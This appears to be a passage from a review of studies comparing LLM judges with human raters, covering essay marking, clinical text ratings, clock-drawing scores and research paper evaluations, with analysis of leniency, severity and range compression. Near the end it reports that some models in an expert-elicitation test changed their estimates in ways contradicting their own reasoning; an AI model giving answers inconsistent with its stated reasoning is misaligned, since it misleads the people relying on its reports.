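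Because of regression to the mean, sorting the essays by a single human mark makes these gaps larger than the real compression. Suppose two equally good markers score a large set of essays, and their marks have the same average (65) and the same spread, and correlate at .6. Marker 2's marks will average 65 + 0.6 × 15 = 74 on the essays that Marker 1 scores at 80, and 56 on those that Marker 1 scores at 50. Marker 2 seems to compress the scale, but Marker 1 would seem to compress it just as much if the researcher sorted the essays by Marker 2's marks. An automated rater that reproduced the experts' true scores perfectly would also average 74 and 56 on the two groups sorted by Marker 1's marks.

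The correlation between human markers therefore shows how much apparent compression to expect. In the example, an unbiased rater's marks rise by 6 points for every 10-point rise in the human mark. In the OPRAISE test, the combined LLM mark rose by only 2.7 points for the same rise. If the correlation between human markers in that test was between .47 and .93, as in the older studies, a second human's marks would have risen by 4.7 to 9.3 points. Errors in the human marks would then explain between about a tenth and three-quarters of the apparent compression. Nobody marked the OPRAISE essays twice independently, so it isn't possible to narrow this range.

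The Cardiff gaps are harder to attribute to luck in the human marks. The predicted LLM mark rose by about 1 point as the human mark rose by 30. Even with a correlation of .47 between human markers, a second human's mark would have risen by about 14 points. However, the estimate combines marks for separate criteria, which are probably noisier than overall marks. Kay and colleagues also deliberately chose essays with a wide range of marks, so their sample contains more of the extreme marks that luck is most likely to have affected. They recommend that future studies compare LLMs with a consensus of several human markers.

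Sunkavalli's check on the ASAP essays measures compression more directly. It sorts the essays by one rater's marks and compares the judges with the other rater. In the example, Marker 2 averages 74 on the essays that Marker 1 scores at 80. If an automated rater averages 69 on those essays, it has compressed their scores by 5 points, although a comparison with Marker 1 would suggest 11. The slopes in the table show how the judges' marks minus the second rater's changed from weaker to stronger essays, so a negative slope means compression.

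| ASAP essay set | Median slope over 11 judges | Width of the scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.72 | 5 points | Compression by all 11 judges |
| 2 | Near zero | 5 points | No compression |
| 7 | −3.28 | 12 points | Compression by all 11 judges |
| 8 | +2.04 | 25 points | The opposite of compression |

On Set 8, which consists of long narratives, the judges separated weak essays from strong ones more than the second rater did. The check assumes the two raters' errors are independent. If both raters overvalue the same confident openings, for instance, this shared error will make their marks agree more closely, and the judges' scores will look more compressed than they are. The Brazilian essays have only one human score each, so Sunkavalli treats the much larger gaps he found there as upper limits.

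Some of the remaining compression may help minimise error. If a rater's marks correlate with the human marks at .4, its squared error is smallest when its marks vary four-tenths as much as the human marks. The combined LLM mark at Manchester Metropolitan correlated at about .39 and varied about half as much as the human marks, so it was slightly too spread out for its accuracy. The combined mark at Cambridge also varied only about half as much but correlated at .68, so it was more compressed than it needed to be. When Corsi and colleagues stretched the combined marks to match the human spread, QWK improved, but the average error was 1.15 points larger than after correcting the offset alone, because stretching also magnified the errors in individual marks.

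### Length, vocabulary and shared errors

The LLMs in the OPRAISE test gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary, or had more complex sentences and more connecting words. Human marks had almost no relationship with these features. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each essay. Five correlated reliably with the human marks, and 20 with the combined LLM mark.

The University of Cambridge's article overstates the evidence when it describes this as rewarding "style over substance". The relationships were mostly small, and at Nottingham the LLM correlations were stronger than the human ones for only 14 of the 33 features. As Corsi and colleagues point out, averaging three models removes some random error, which strengthens any correlation, whereas the human marks kept all their random error. A longer essay may also contain more evidence and deserve a higher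 mark. To show that LLMs reward length itself, researchers would have to show that lengthening an essay without improving it raises its mark.

The three models also agreed with each other much more than with the human markers. All three marks were too high, or all three too low, on 63% of essays, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the models' errors were independent. This suggests that the models share a bias, which would explain why combining them didn't reliably beat the best single model.

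But errors in the human marks would produce some of the same agreement. If a tired marker gives a good essay 58 and the models give it 64, 65 and 66, all three models count as too high. The models' errors still correlated at .74 to .78 after the researchers adjusted for the human mark, but the models could all be responding to real quality that the human mark missed. A second independent human mark would help here too, because if the models share a bias, their errors should be similar whichever human mark they are measured against.

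### Models and versions

Sunkavalli's audit is the best of these studies for comparing models, because every model scored the same essays with the same rubric. It covers 2,377 essays (977 Brazilian and 1,400 from ASAP) and twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher. Sunkavalli wrote down his hypotheses and methods before collecting the scores, but the dated record is in files that he controls. He limited each reply to 100 tokens (short pieces of text), so the models couldn't reason at length before giving a score. Models that can may behave differently.

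The judges' average scores on the Brazilian essays spanned 219 points. These differences in severity accounted for 17% of the variation in scores, while differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 57%.

A judge's severity on one exam is a poor guide to its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Brazilian essays. On the ASAP essays, it was too severe by an average of 19% of the score range, more severe than most of the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe judge on the Brazilian essays, was close to the middle of the group on ASAP.

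Severity also changed between versions of a model. The table shows how much higher or lower the newer version scored the same Brazilian essays.

| Change of version | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

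A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability would see its results fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. QWK clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity without affecting agreement with human marks, which would make them hard to notice. He reached all the models through one hosting service, so a change in how the service ran a model could also have contributed. The service withdrew his access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so that model has no ASAP scores. An organisation can use human-marked essays to correct much of a judge's offset, but it has to measure the offset again for each new version.

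Models can differ just as much when they rate teaching materials. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs score 12 school science units from 0 to 3 on each of nine criteria. Two science education experts then recorded whether they agreed with each score.

| Model | Average score (out of 3) | Experts agreed with the score | Experts agreed with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
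| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37% | 82% |

He and colleagues chose only units that already had a reputation for high quality, which weakens the evidence that Gemini is the best judge. Gemini's average score of 2.96 means that at least 95% of its scores were 3s, the maximum, so the experts would have agreed more than 80% of the time with a program that gave every unit full marks. The study can't show whether Gemini or GPT-4o would recognise a bad unit. The experts also saw each model's score before giving their opinion, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

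Claude was probably too severe, given that the units were good and the experts rejected most of its scores. The experts usually accepted its reasoning, which suggests that it found much the same faults as they did but took more marks off for them. For example, it gave a lesson on insulating a cup of water 1 out of 3, partly because the lesson didn't explicitly require students to explain why their designs worked. GPT-4o gave the lesson 2 and Gemini gave it 3. The experts' scores could differ by just as much. One gave a lesson on balancing sculptures a 3 for encouraging students to test and revise their ideas, and the other gave it a 1 because students weren't asked to use concepts such as force.

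A Claude model was also the most severe in the OPRAISE test and on the Brazilian essays. He and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training makes Claude more conservative, but they didn't test this. Two consecutive versions of Sonnet differed by 133 points, so severity isn't fixed across the Claude family.

### Prompts and rubrics

Giving an LLM judge more guidance doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Corsi and colleagues tested 27 prompts, which varied in how much of the rubric they included, what information they gave about the usual spread of grades, and whether the model gave a mark directly, scored each criterion or chose a degree class first. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5.

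The full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points and made no difference to the other two models. Telling the models how common each grade was reduced the average error by about half a point for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT-5.4. A warning against compressing the marks helped none of them, and it lowered Claude's and GPT-5.4's marks, which were already too low. The best prompt also varied between universities, but the comparison included only 27 essays from one university, so some of that variation may be chance.

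Kay and colleagues suggest that rubrics encourage compression. Rubrics often separate the top grades with words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". Experienced markers learn what these words mean in their department, but an LLM has only the words. What markers learn would be an example of the community knowledge that Collins describes, and the LLM's lack of it could explain why the full rubric didn't help in the OPRAISE test. Neither study tested this explanation, which could be done by replacing those words with specific descriptions of what each grade requires.

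Small changes to a rubric can alter which judges are severe. Sunkavalli reworded his rubrics without changing their meaning and compared the judges' order of severity before and after, using a statistic that equals 1 when two orders are identical. It was .89 for the Portuguese rubric but only .56 for the English one. When he asked for one overall score on the Brazilian essays instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity changed by as much as 0.8 standard deviations of the human marks.

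### Essays, exam questions and plots

The kind of work being marked may affect how closely LLMs agree with human markers more than the choice of model does. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs mark several kinds of physics work at Durham University. The rank correlation between the LLMs' marks and the human marks was above .6 for exam and textbook questions, above .83 for scientific plots that students make with code, and close to zero for essays.

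Without marking guidance, the LLMs marked the essays more harshly than the human markers did. Showing them example essays with marks brought their average close to the human average, but it also narrowed the range of their marks, and the correlation with the human marks stayed near zero. The examples helped the models give roughly the right level of marks but didn't help them tell which essays were better.

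On the questions, the LLMs marked more accurately when given an official solution. The researchers also supplied false solutions to test whether the models would check the physics independently. These made the marks less accurate, so the models relied on them at least partly, but the ranking of the answers stayed about the same.

The comparison between kinds of work is imperfect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to the questions, and real students may make different mistakes. The essay results come from only 55 scripts of five essays each, so a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation as high as about .27. Yeadon and colleagues stress that unreliable human marks limit what any such comparison can show.

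## Side-by-side ratings in medicine

In medicine, people rate both texts and patients. A hospital might score an AI-written discharge summary for accuracy, and a triage nurse judges how urgently someone needs a doctor. Recent comparisons of LLM judges with clinicians mostly concern texts. The LLM judges are sometimes more lenient than clinicians and sometimes more severe, often depending on the criterion.

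### Lenient scores for health messages

Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, compared three LLMs with experts on health messages about preventing infections and about antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes stop responding to drugs. Other LLMs had written the messages, in English and Italian, and three experts had rated them for an earlier study. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the experts' criteria to score the messages from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) for reliability, information quality, contribution to tackling resistance, persuasiveness and overall quality. The experts together provided 101 evaluations, or 505 scores, as did each model.

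| Rater | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Scores of 4 | Scores of 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12% | 14% | 38% | 33% | 3% | 3.03 |
| Claude | 0% | 3% | 39% | 50% | 8% | 3.63 |
| ChatGPT | 1% | 11% | 27% | 46% | 15% | 3.62 |
| Gemini | 0% | 11% | 27% | 41% | 22% | 3.74 |

The models were therefore 0.6 to 0.7 points too lenient on average, by the experts' standard. Claude and Gemini never gave a 1.

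Di Pumpo and colleagues express the gap as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Experts gave a 4 or 5 in 36% of cases, which is odds of 0.57, and Gemini did so in 63%, which is odds of 1.69. Dividing Gemini's odds by the experts' gives an odds ratio of about 2.9. For scores of 5 alone, the ratio is 8.2, because the experts hardly ever gave a 5. The researchers assume in their statistical model that the ratio is the same at every step of the scale, and they estimate it at 3.92 for Gemini, 3.07 for ChatGPT and 2.83 for Claude.

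The odds ratios rise to 5.73, 4.35 and 3.92 when the model accounts for the domain, the message and the LLM that wrote it. Di Pumpo and colleagues take this as a sign that the real gap is larger than it first seemed. But odds ratios usually grow when a model accounts for other sources of variation, even if those sources affect every rater equally, as they should when everyone rates the same messages. The offset is still 0.6 to 0.7 points.

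Some of the odds ratios for single domains are very large, such as those for Claude and Gemini on persuasiveness and contribution to tackling resistance, which range from 46 to 83. These figures are unstable because some scores were rare or absent within a domain. For example, if experts gave 50 of 101 messages a 4 or 5 and a model gave 100 of them a 4 or 5, the odds ratio would be 102. If the model gave 99 of them a 4 or 5 instead, the ratio would fall to about 50. Di Pumpo and colleagues advise readers to trust the direction of these results more than their size.

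The leniency didn't extend to every domain. Claude and Gemini scored information quality lower than the experts did, with odds ratios of 0.51 and 0.40, and ChatGPT's scores didn't clearly differ from the experts'. The study had no human-written messages, so its results can't show whether the models are lenient in general or prefer the way LLMs write.

### Offsets that cancel out across criteria

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) compared six open-weight LLMs, which a hospital can run on its own computers, with clinical experts on documents from a German university hospital. Experts and LLMs scored two sets of AI-written summaries, one of medical reports and one of nursing notes, from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The table shows the average offset of gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose for closer analysis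 because it agreed relatively well with the experts.

| Criterion | Offset on report summaries | Offset on nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The largest offset was in the report summaries, where the judge scored succinctness 1.31 points too high. The five nursing offsets in the table average +0.03. Someone who combined those criteria into one score would see almost no bias, although the judge scored thoroughness a full point too low and accuracy half a point too high.

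*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a more favourable result. A judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini scored English summaries of patient records on nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Its intraclass correlation with clinicians was .818, and the median difference in scores was zero. The judge may have been unbiased on every attribute, but the median across all nine could also be zero if it scored some attributes higher than clinicians did and others lower.

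Pakull and colleagues estimate that replacing the experts with gpt-oss-120b would change 57.2% of the individual ratings. This figure overstates the problem, because it counts a move from 4 to 5 as a change and experts also differ from one another. On the nursing summaries, the average error of most judges was statistically indistinguishable from the human benchmark of 0.82 points. On the report summaries, where the human benchmark was 0.53, every judge did worse.

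The researchers also found that the judges' score distributions differed most from the experts' on items where the experts all agreed. They interpret this as a pull towards the average. However, their measure penalises any deviation more heavily when the experts all agree. The judges' average error in points was slightly smaller on those items, so this result is weak evidence of a pull towards the average.

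*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, by Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), also reports offsets of opposite sign. GPT-4o and four clinicians rated nine AI-written answers to questions about HIV patients on a scale of 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave lower scores than the clinicians for understanding the question, but its safety scores were 1.22 points higher than theirs. Nine answers are too few to measure these gaps precisely. The rank correlation for safety was .82, so GPT-4o put the answers in roughly the same order as the clinicians did, despite its higher scores.

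### Students' summaries of patients

Medical students learn to condense a patient's story into a short summary statement. A weak one might report that Mr Miller had several episodes of chest pain. A better one would give his age and risk factors and describe acute pressure behind the breastbone that spreads to his left arm. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) compared four LLMs' ratings of 122 such statements with those of two experts. Students had written the statements about six virtual patients.

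The experts had agreed on scores for six components of each statement. Two were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the facts were correct. The other four, such as whether the statement used precise terms like "acute" or narrowed the possible diagnoses, were scored from 0 to 2. The models did best when the prompt contained three scored examples with reasons for the scores. Mistral Large then matched the experts exactly on 77% of scores, Claude Sonnet 4 on 71%, GPT-4o on 67% and the much smaller Mistral 7B on 60%. Agreement was generally higher on the yes-or-no questions. Without examples or instructions to reason step by step, Claude gave essentially identical scores in all five runs, but only 59% of its scores matched the experts'.

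These percentages don't show whether a model was too lenient or too severe. Stadler and colleagues suspect a systematic offset because some models' repeated scores had a high intraclass correlation but lower exact agreement. But both statistics compare a model's own scores with each other, so neither can show an offset from the experts. The intraclass correlation is also for the average of five runs, so it is higher than it would be for a single run.

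### Word overlap and LLM judges

Researchers used to score free-text answers automatically by measuring how closely each answer resembled a reference answer. Some measures count shared words or phrases, and others compare numerical representations of meaning. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of measure with LLM judges. Seven LLMs answered 25 questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases, and three specialist physicians rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

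| Automated rater | Rank correlation with physicians |
|---|---|
| METEOR (matching words) | .24 |
| ROUGE-L (shared word sequences) | .33 |
| BLEU (shared phrases) | .36 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | .41 |
| Four open-weight LLM judges | .51 to .61 |
| GPT-4o | .73 |
| GPT-4 | .76 |

Word overlap is a poor measure of accuracy because a correct answer can use different words from the reference, while a dangerous one may differ only by a missing "not". In the HIV study, the reference answer to one question named *Cryptosporidium parvum* as the likely cause of a patient's illness. Gemini 2.5 Pro named *Cryptosporidium* and explained why, but didn't specify the species. Its answer scored 0.15 out of 1 on the researchers' overlap measure, whereas a reworded copy of the reference answer scored 1.

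Zhao and colleagues gave every automated rater the same reference answers, which GPT-4 had written and the physicians had rated 4.77 on average. These answers may have favoured the GPT judges, although the GPT judges also had the highest correlations without reference answers.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the judges' scores were too high or too low, but in their published averages, GPT-4 scored the answers about 0.1 points lower than the physicians did, while GPT-4o scored them 0.2 points higher and the open-weight Gemma 3 scored them 0.6 points higher. If a hospital decided to publish answers with a score of at least 4, many would probably qualify on Gemma 3's scores but not on the physicians'.

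### Machine-written and clinician-written texts

An offset can also depend on who wrote the text. In an early example with GPT-4-era judges, *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 157 messages from prostate cancer patients. Clinicians at the Mayo Clinic preferred the human care team's replies for completeness, correctness and clarity, and preferred a GPT-4-based bot's replies only for empathy. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 gave the bot's replies higher total scores than the care team's, by about 2 points out of 20. These judges favoured the bot even though they were more severe than the clinicians overall.

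Pakull and colleagues found a similar preference with newer judges. They asked experts and LLMs to choose between human-written and AI-written discharge summaries on several criteria. The experts chose the human-written summary 85% of the time and the AI-written one 7% of the time, with ties making up the rest. gpt-oss-120b chose the human-written summary 66% of the time and the AI-written one 34% of the time, with no ties. All six LLM judges leaned towards the AI-written summaries more than the experts did. Most leaned towards them more strongly than the model that had written them, so recognising their own writing can't be the main explanation.

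The judges also changed their choice on 17% to 34% of items, depending on the model, when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries. This instability helps explain why gpt-oss-120b disagreed with the experts' verdict on 41.7% of pairs, much more than the overall shift in preference would require.

Clinicians' writing may also contain facts that an LLM judge can't verify. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, a system that checks statements about a patient's hospital stay against the patient's record. Its designers tested it on clinician-written and AI-written accounts of 100 patients, and its verdicts matched those of clinicians on up to 92.7% of sentences. But it often labelled clinicians' statements as unsupported because they included details that weren't in the record. A doctor who remembers what a patient's daughter said on the ward can write a true sentence that fails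 this check, which is much less likely to happen in an AI-written account based only on the record.

### Rating a patient instead of a text

The clock drawing test is a quick way to screen for cognitive impairment. A patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* compares LLM scores with human scores on 597 drawings by older Americans. The researchers chose about 100 drawings with each human score.

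GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings. But of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, it gave 57 a score of 1, and of the 100 that people had scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4. The paper attributes this to a tendency to avoid extreme scores. The pattern was stronger in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and it also appeared in a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

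Some of this pattern is inevitable, because an error on a drawing with a score of 0 or 5 can only go towards the middle. The researchers therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on human-scored drawings. GPT-5 made errors towards the middle on 34% of drawings and the trained model on 26%. The difference is real but much smaller than the raw figures for the extremes suggest, and some of it may reflect GPT-5's lower overall accuracy.

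GPT-5 gave the top score of 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4, but to only 22 of those that people had scored 5. According to the paper, this shows that GPT-5 can give extreme scores but tends not to give them when they are deserved. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 couldn't tell 4s from 5s. Adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy from 22% to 52% on the 5s, but only from 35% to 41% on the 0s.

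### Why equal errors have unequal costs

In the paper, a score of 3 or below counts as a sign of possible impairment, so giving a 1 instead of a 0, or a 4 instead of a 5, doesn't change the screening result. The harmful errors are those that cross the line between 3 and 4. When a drawing that deserves a 3 gets a 4, a possible dementia may go uninvestigated, while the reverse error usually leads to more tests and some worry for the patient.

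| Rater | Average error in points | Missed, per 100 impaired drawings | False alarms, per 100 unimpaired drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained image model | 0.52 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 3 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 1 | 72 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 4 | 69 |

GPT-5 has the smallest average error of the LLMs, but it also misses more impaired drawings than any of the others. Whether Gemini would be a better choice depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are and on how common impairment is. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom produce impaired drawings, and the error rates in the table hold. GPT-5 would miss 12 of them and raise 171 false alarms, while Gemini would miss 1 and raise 648. Gemini would therefore raise about 43 extra false alarms for each extra case it found. In a specialist clinic where half the patients produced impaired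 drawings, it would raise about five.

Some errors in texts are also more harmful than others. Pakull and colleagues had LLMs look for mistakes in letters to cancer patients. One version of Qwen3-235B, with detailed rules in its prompt, found 90% of the major and critical errors that experts had marked, more than any other judge. The uncertainty range for the share it missed is 5% to 18%. It also raised so many false alarms that it had the lowest overall agreement with the experts. With the same rules, a version of the model that reasons at length was right in a larger share of its alarms but found only 62% of the serious errors. A hospital that chose its judge by overall agreement would therefore reject the one that found the largest share of serious errors.

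The same problem can arise in triage, where staff sort patients by urgency. Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent category than a physician would. Suppose physicians consider 50 of 1,000 patients to be emergencies. An automated rater sends 10 of those 50 to the waiting room and wrongly treats 10 of the other 950 as emergencies. It agrees with the physicians on 98% of patients and its offset is zero, but it has under-triaged a fifth of the emergencies. Range compression would produce this pattern. To detect it, researchers have to report under-triage as a share of the emergencies, because the under-triaged patients are only 1% of all patients.

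Even a rater that makes the best possible estimate of severity can make the wrong decision about a patient. Suppose a patient's notes are brief, and similar notes come from people with a minor illness (severity 30 out of 100) nine times out of ten and from people with an emergency (severity 90) one time in ten. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is 36, so if the cut score is 60, the patient waits. But suppose missing an emergency does 20 times as much harm as examining someone unnecessarily. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 20 = 2 if the patient waits and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if the patient is examined immediately. The patient should be seen at once, even though the estimate of 36 is correct on average. A triage system therefore needs the probability of an emergency as well as an estimate of average severity.

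## Side-by-side ratings of research, policy options and professional work

LLM judges can be lenient on one criterion and severe on another when they rate research papers and business documents, as they can with medical texts. Most comparisons with experts are small because few people are qualified to rate such work and their time is expensive.

### Economics papers and paid evaluators

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes their evaluations. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared these evaluations with GPT-5 Pro's ratings of the same 45 papers. Each paper had about two expert evaluators on average. GPT-5 Pro received each paper as a PDF, along with the guidelines the experts had used.

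Experts and GPT-5 Pro rated each paper on seven criteria, using percentiles from 0 to 100. A score of 80 means the paper is better than 80% of the serious recent work in its area. The overall scores averaged 74.2 from the experts and 80.6 from GPT-5 Pro.

| Criterion | Offset of GPT-5 Pro | Rank correlation, GPT-5 Pro with experts' average | Rank correlation, one expert with another |
|---|---|---|---|
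| Overall | +6.4 | .52 | .43 |
| Claims and evidence | +4.0 | .39 | .40 |
| Methods | +4.5 | .54 | .36 |
| Advancing knowledge | +7.9 | .46 | .18 |
| Logic and communication | +9.6 | .28 | .23 |
| Open science | −17.0 | .13 | −.03 |
| Global relevance | +6.1 | .43 | .13 |

The overall offset is uncertain because there are so few papers. The published errors imply a 95% range of about 2 to 11 points, so GPT-5 Pro was probably lenient overall, but perhaps only slightly.

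Open science, which covers reproducibility and the availability of data and code, is the exception. The experts' average rating was 17 points higher than the model's. Experts hardly agreed on which papers were better in this respect, but random disagreement between them wouldn't produce that gap. GPT-5 Pro may have given lower ratings because it had only the PDF. If a paper's data were online but the paper didn't mention them, an expert could have found them, whereas the model might have rated the paper as if they didn't exist. Klotzbücher and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Adding a link to the data to each PDF and asking for new ratings would test it.

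Klotzbücher and colleagues also report that GPT-5 Pro compressed the scale, rating the best papers lower than the experts did and the worst ones higher. Regression to the mean explains part of this. Two experts' overall scores had a Pearson correlation of .57, which implies that even if a rater gave every paper its true score, those scores would rise by only about 7 points for each 10-point rise in the experts' average.

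Compression towards the middle of the scale can't explain the leniency, because the experts' average was well above 50 and pulling scores towards 50 would have made GPT-5 Pro's average lower than theirs. GPT-5 Pro may have started from a high estimate for papers of this kind, or it may score leniently in general. The researchers suspect that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want, inflates scores and discourages extreme ones, but they didn't test this either.

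### Whether GPT-5 Pro is as good as another expert

Klotzbücher and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Pro's ratings are comparable to those of an additional expert. Their main evidence is the rank correlation for overall quality. The table compares GPT-5 Pro with the experts' average, which raises its correlation because the average contains less random error than one expert's score. Adjusted for this, GPT-5 Pro's correlation is .44, almost the same as the .43 between two experts.

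The Pearson correlation is less favourable to GPT-5 Pro. It was .34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average, and the same kind of adjustment would lower it to about .30, compared with .57 between two experts. A few papers that the experts rated very low could explain the gap, because outlying scores affect Pearson correlation much more than rank correlation. The gap could also be due to chance, since the human figure comes from only 37 pairs of ratings. But an editor who mainly wants to catch seriously flawed papers shouldn't assume that GPT-5 Pro is as good as a second expert.

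GPT-5 Pro looks better than an expert on two criteria, advancing knowledge and global relevance. Experts' ratings of how much a paper advanced knowledge correlated at only .18 with each other, so even a perfect rater would correlate at only about .54 with the average of two experts. GPT-5 Pro reached .46. It also came close to the corresponding maximum for global relevance. But with so few papers, these correlations could easily be off by .25 in either direction, so they don't establish that the model is nearly perfect on either criterion.

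All of these figures may be too high if GPT-5 Pro's training data included the evaluations, which The Unjournal publishes. The researchers can't rule out that the data included the papers or discussions of them. They told the model to ignore any prior information about the authors or the paper's publication history, but this may not work.

### Other models on the same papers

Not all LLMs show this leniency. *Appendix A* to the study gives results for five more models, two of which rated too few papers for reliable figures. The table shows overall scores for the other three and for GPT-5 Pro.

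| Model | Papers | Offset | Rank correlation with experts' average | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 45 | +6.4 | .52 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | −7.6 | .48 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45 | −5.3 | .31 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 0.0 | .12 | 13.1 |

GPT-4o-mini had no offset, but it was the worst at telling good papers from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest offset, but it ranked the papers almost as well as GPT-5 Pro, and its Pearson correlation with the experts' average was .57, well above GPT-5 Pro's. A journal that could correct for a constant offset might therefore prefer Claude, although the comparison isn't exact because Claude rated fewer papers.

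An earlier version of the project, *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and Zhang, 2025), covered only GPT-5 Pro. It found that the model raised many of the same problems as the experts but gave more generous scores and narrower ranges of uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem on the school science units, taking off too many marks for faults that the experts mostly accepted. An LLM judge can therefore recognise a fault but give it too much or too little weight.

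### UK research scores by field

Much larger samples exist for published research, but they measure quality less directly. The UK government periodically assesses the research of its universities, and the 2021 assessment helped decide how to distribute about £14 billion. Two experts rated each article from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. The organisers destroyed the individual ratings but published how many outputs from each department received each rating.

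Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, had ChatGPT 4o score 107,212 of these articles from their titles and abstracts. He averaged five scores for each article and compared the result with the average expert rating for articles from the same department. The rank correlation was .42 across all articles. It was positive in 33 of 34 fields (all but Classics) and statistically significant in 31.

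ChatGPT's scores also correlated more strongly with departmental quality than early citation counts did in 26 fields. Across all fields, early citation counts had a correlation of .22 with departmental quality. ChatGPT still had the stronger correlation in 21 fields when Thelwall used citation counts from December 2024, after the articles had had more time to be cited. Citations are a weak indicator of quality in the arts and humanities, so outperforming them there doesn't require much accuracy.

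These results don't show whether ChatGPT was lenient or severe. Thelwall compared only the order of the scores, because ChatGPT had rated articles more generously than experts in earlier studies and he would have had to rescale its scores anyway.

A department's average rating is also a poor substitute for the quality of an individual article. Suppose a field has two equally large departments, with average ratings of 2.8 and 3.2 stars and a standard deviation of 0.7 within each. A rater that reproduced every expert rating exactly would have a correlation of only about .27 with the departmental averages, while one that couldn't judge articles but recognised which department each came from would have a correlation of 1.

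ChatGPT's ratings could have benefited from knowledge of the departments' results, which are public. Thelwall names this as his study's main limitation. The prompts didn't name the authors or universities, but a model trained on an article might connect it with its department. The department's general reputation could then influence the rating, even without the official results. Thelwall finds some reassurance in small studies with private scores, including one of 51 papers by a single author, where ChatGPT's ratings still correlated with the human ones. Those studies make it unlikely that the model relies entirely on published results, but they can't show how much reputation contributed to the correlations in the 34 fields.

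His sample also excludes some of the articles most relevant to the theory of shrinkage. In each field, he removed the 10% of articles with the shortest abstracts, because these were often missing or trivial, so we can't tell from his results whether ChatGPT rates good articles lower when it has little to read. He cites earlier work in which ChatGPT's scores were more accurate when it read only titles and abstracts than when it read full texts. More text therefore doesn't always make an LLM judge more accurate, though it would if the judge combined all the evidence ideally.

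### Estimates and policy options

Policymakers sometimes need a number that nobody has measured, such as how many deaths a new pollution limit would prevent. One way to estimate it is structured expert elicitation, in which experts read the same evidence, give a range of plausible values, and revise their estimates after discussion.

In a small test in the summer of 2025, ten LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered two questions of this kind. One was about the length of the largest living giant squid, and the other was about how reducing fine-particle pollution to the World Health Organization's guideline level would affect UK deaths. The models were told to use only the evidence file. Each model answered each question five times.

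The models' final central estimates for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres. All the models gave coherent initial answers, but during a required check of their work, about half sometimes changed their numbers in ways that contradicted their own reasoning. No expert panel answered the same questions, so the test can't show whether the models' estimates were too high or too low compared with experts' estimates.

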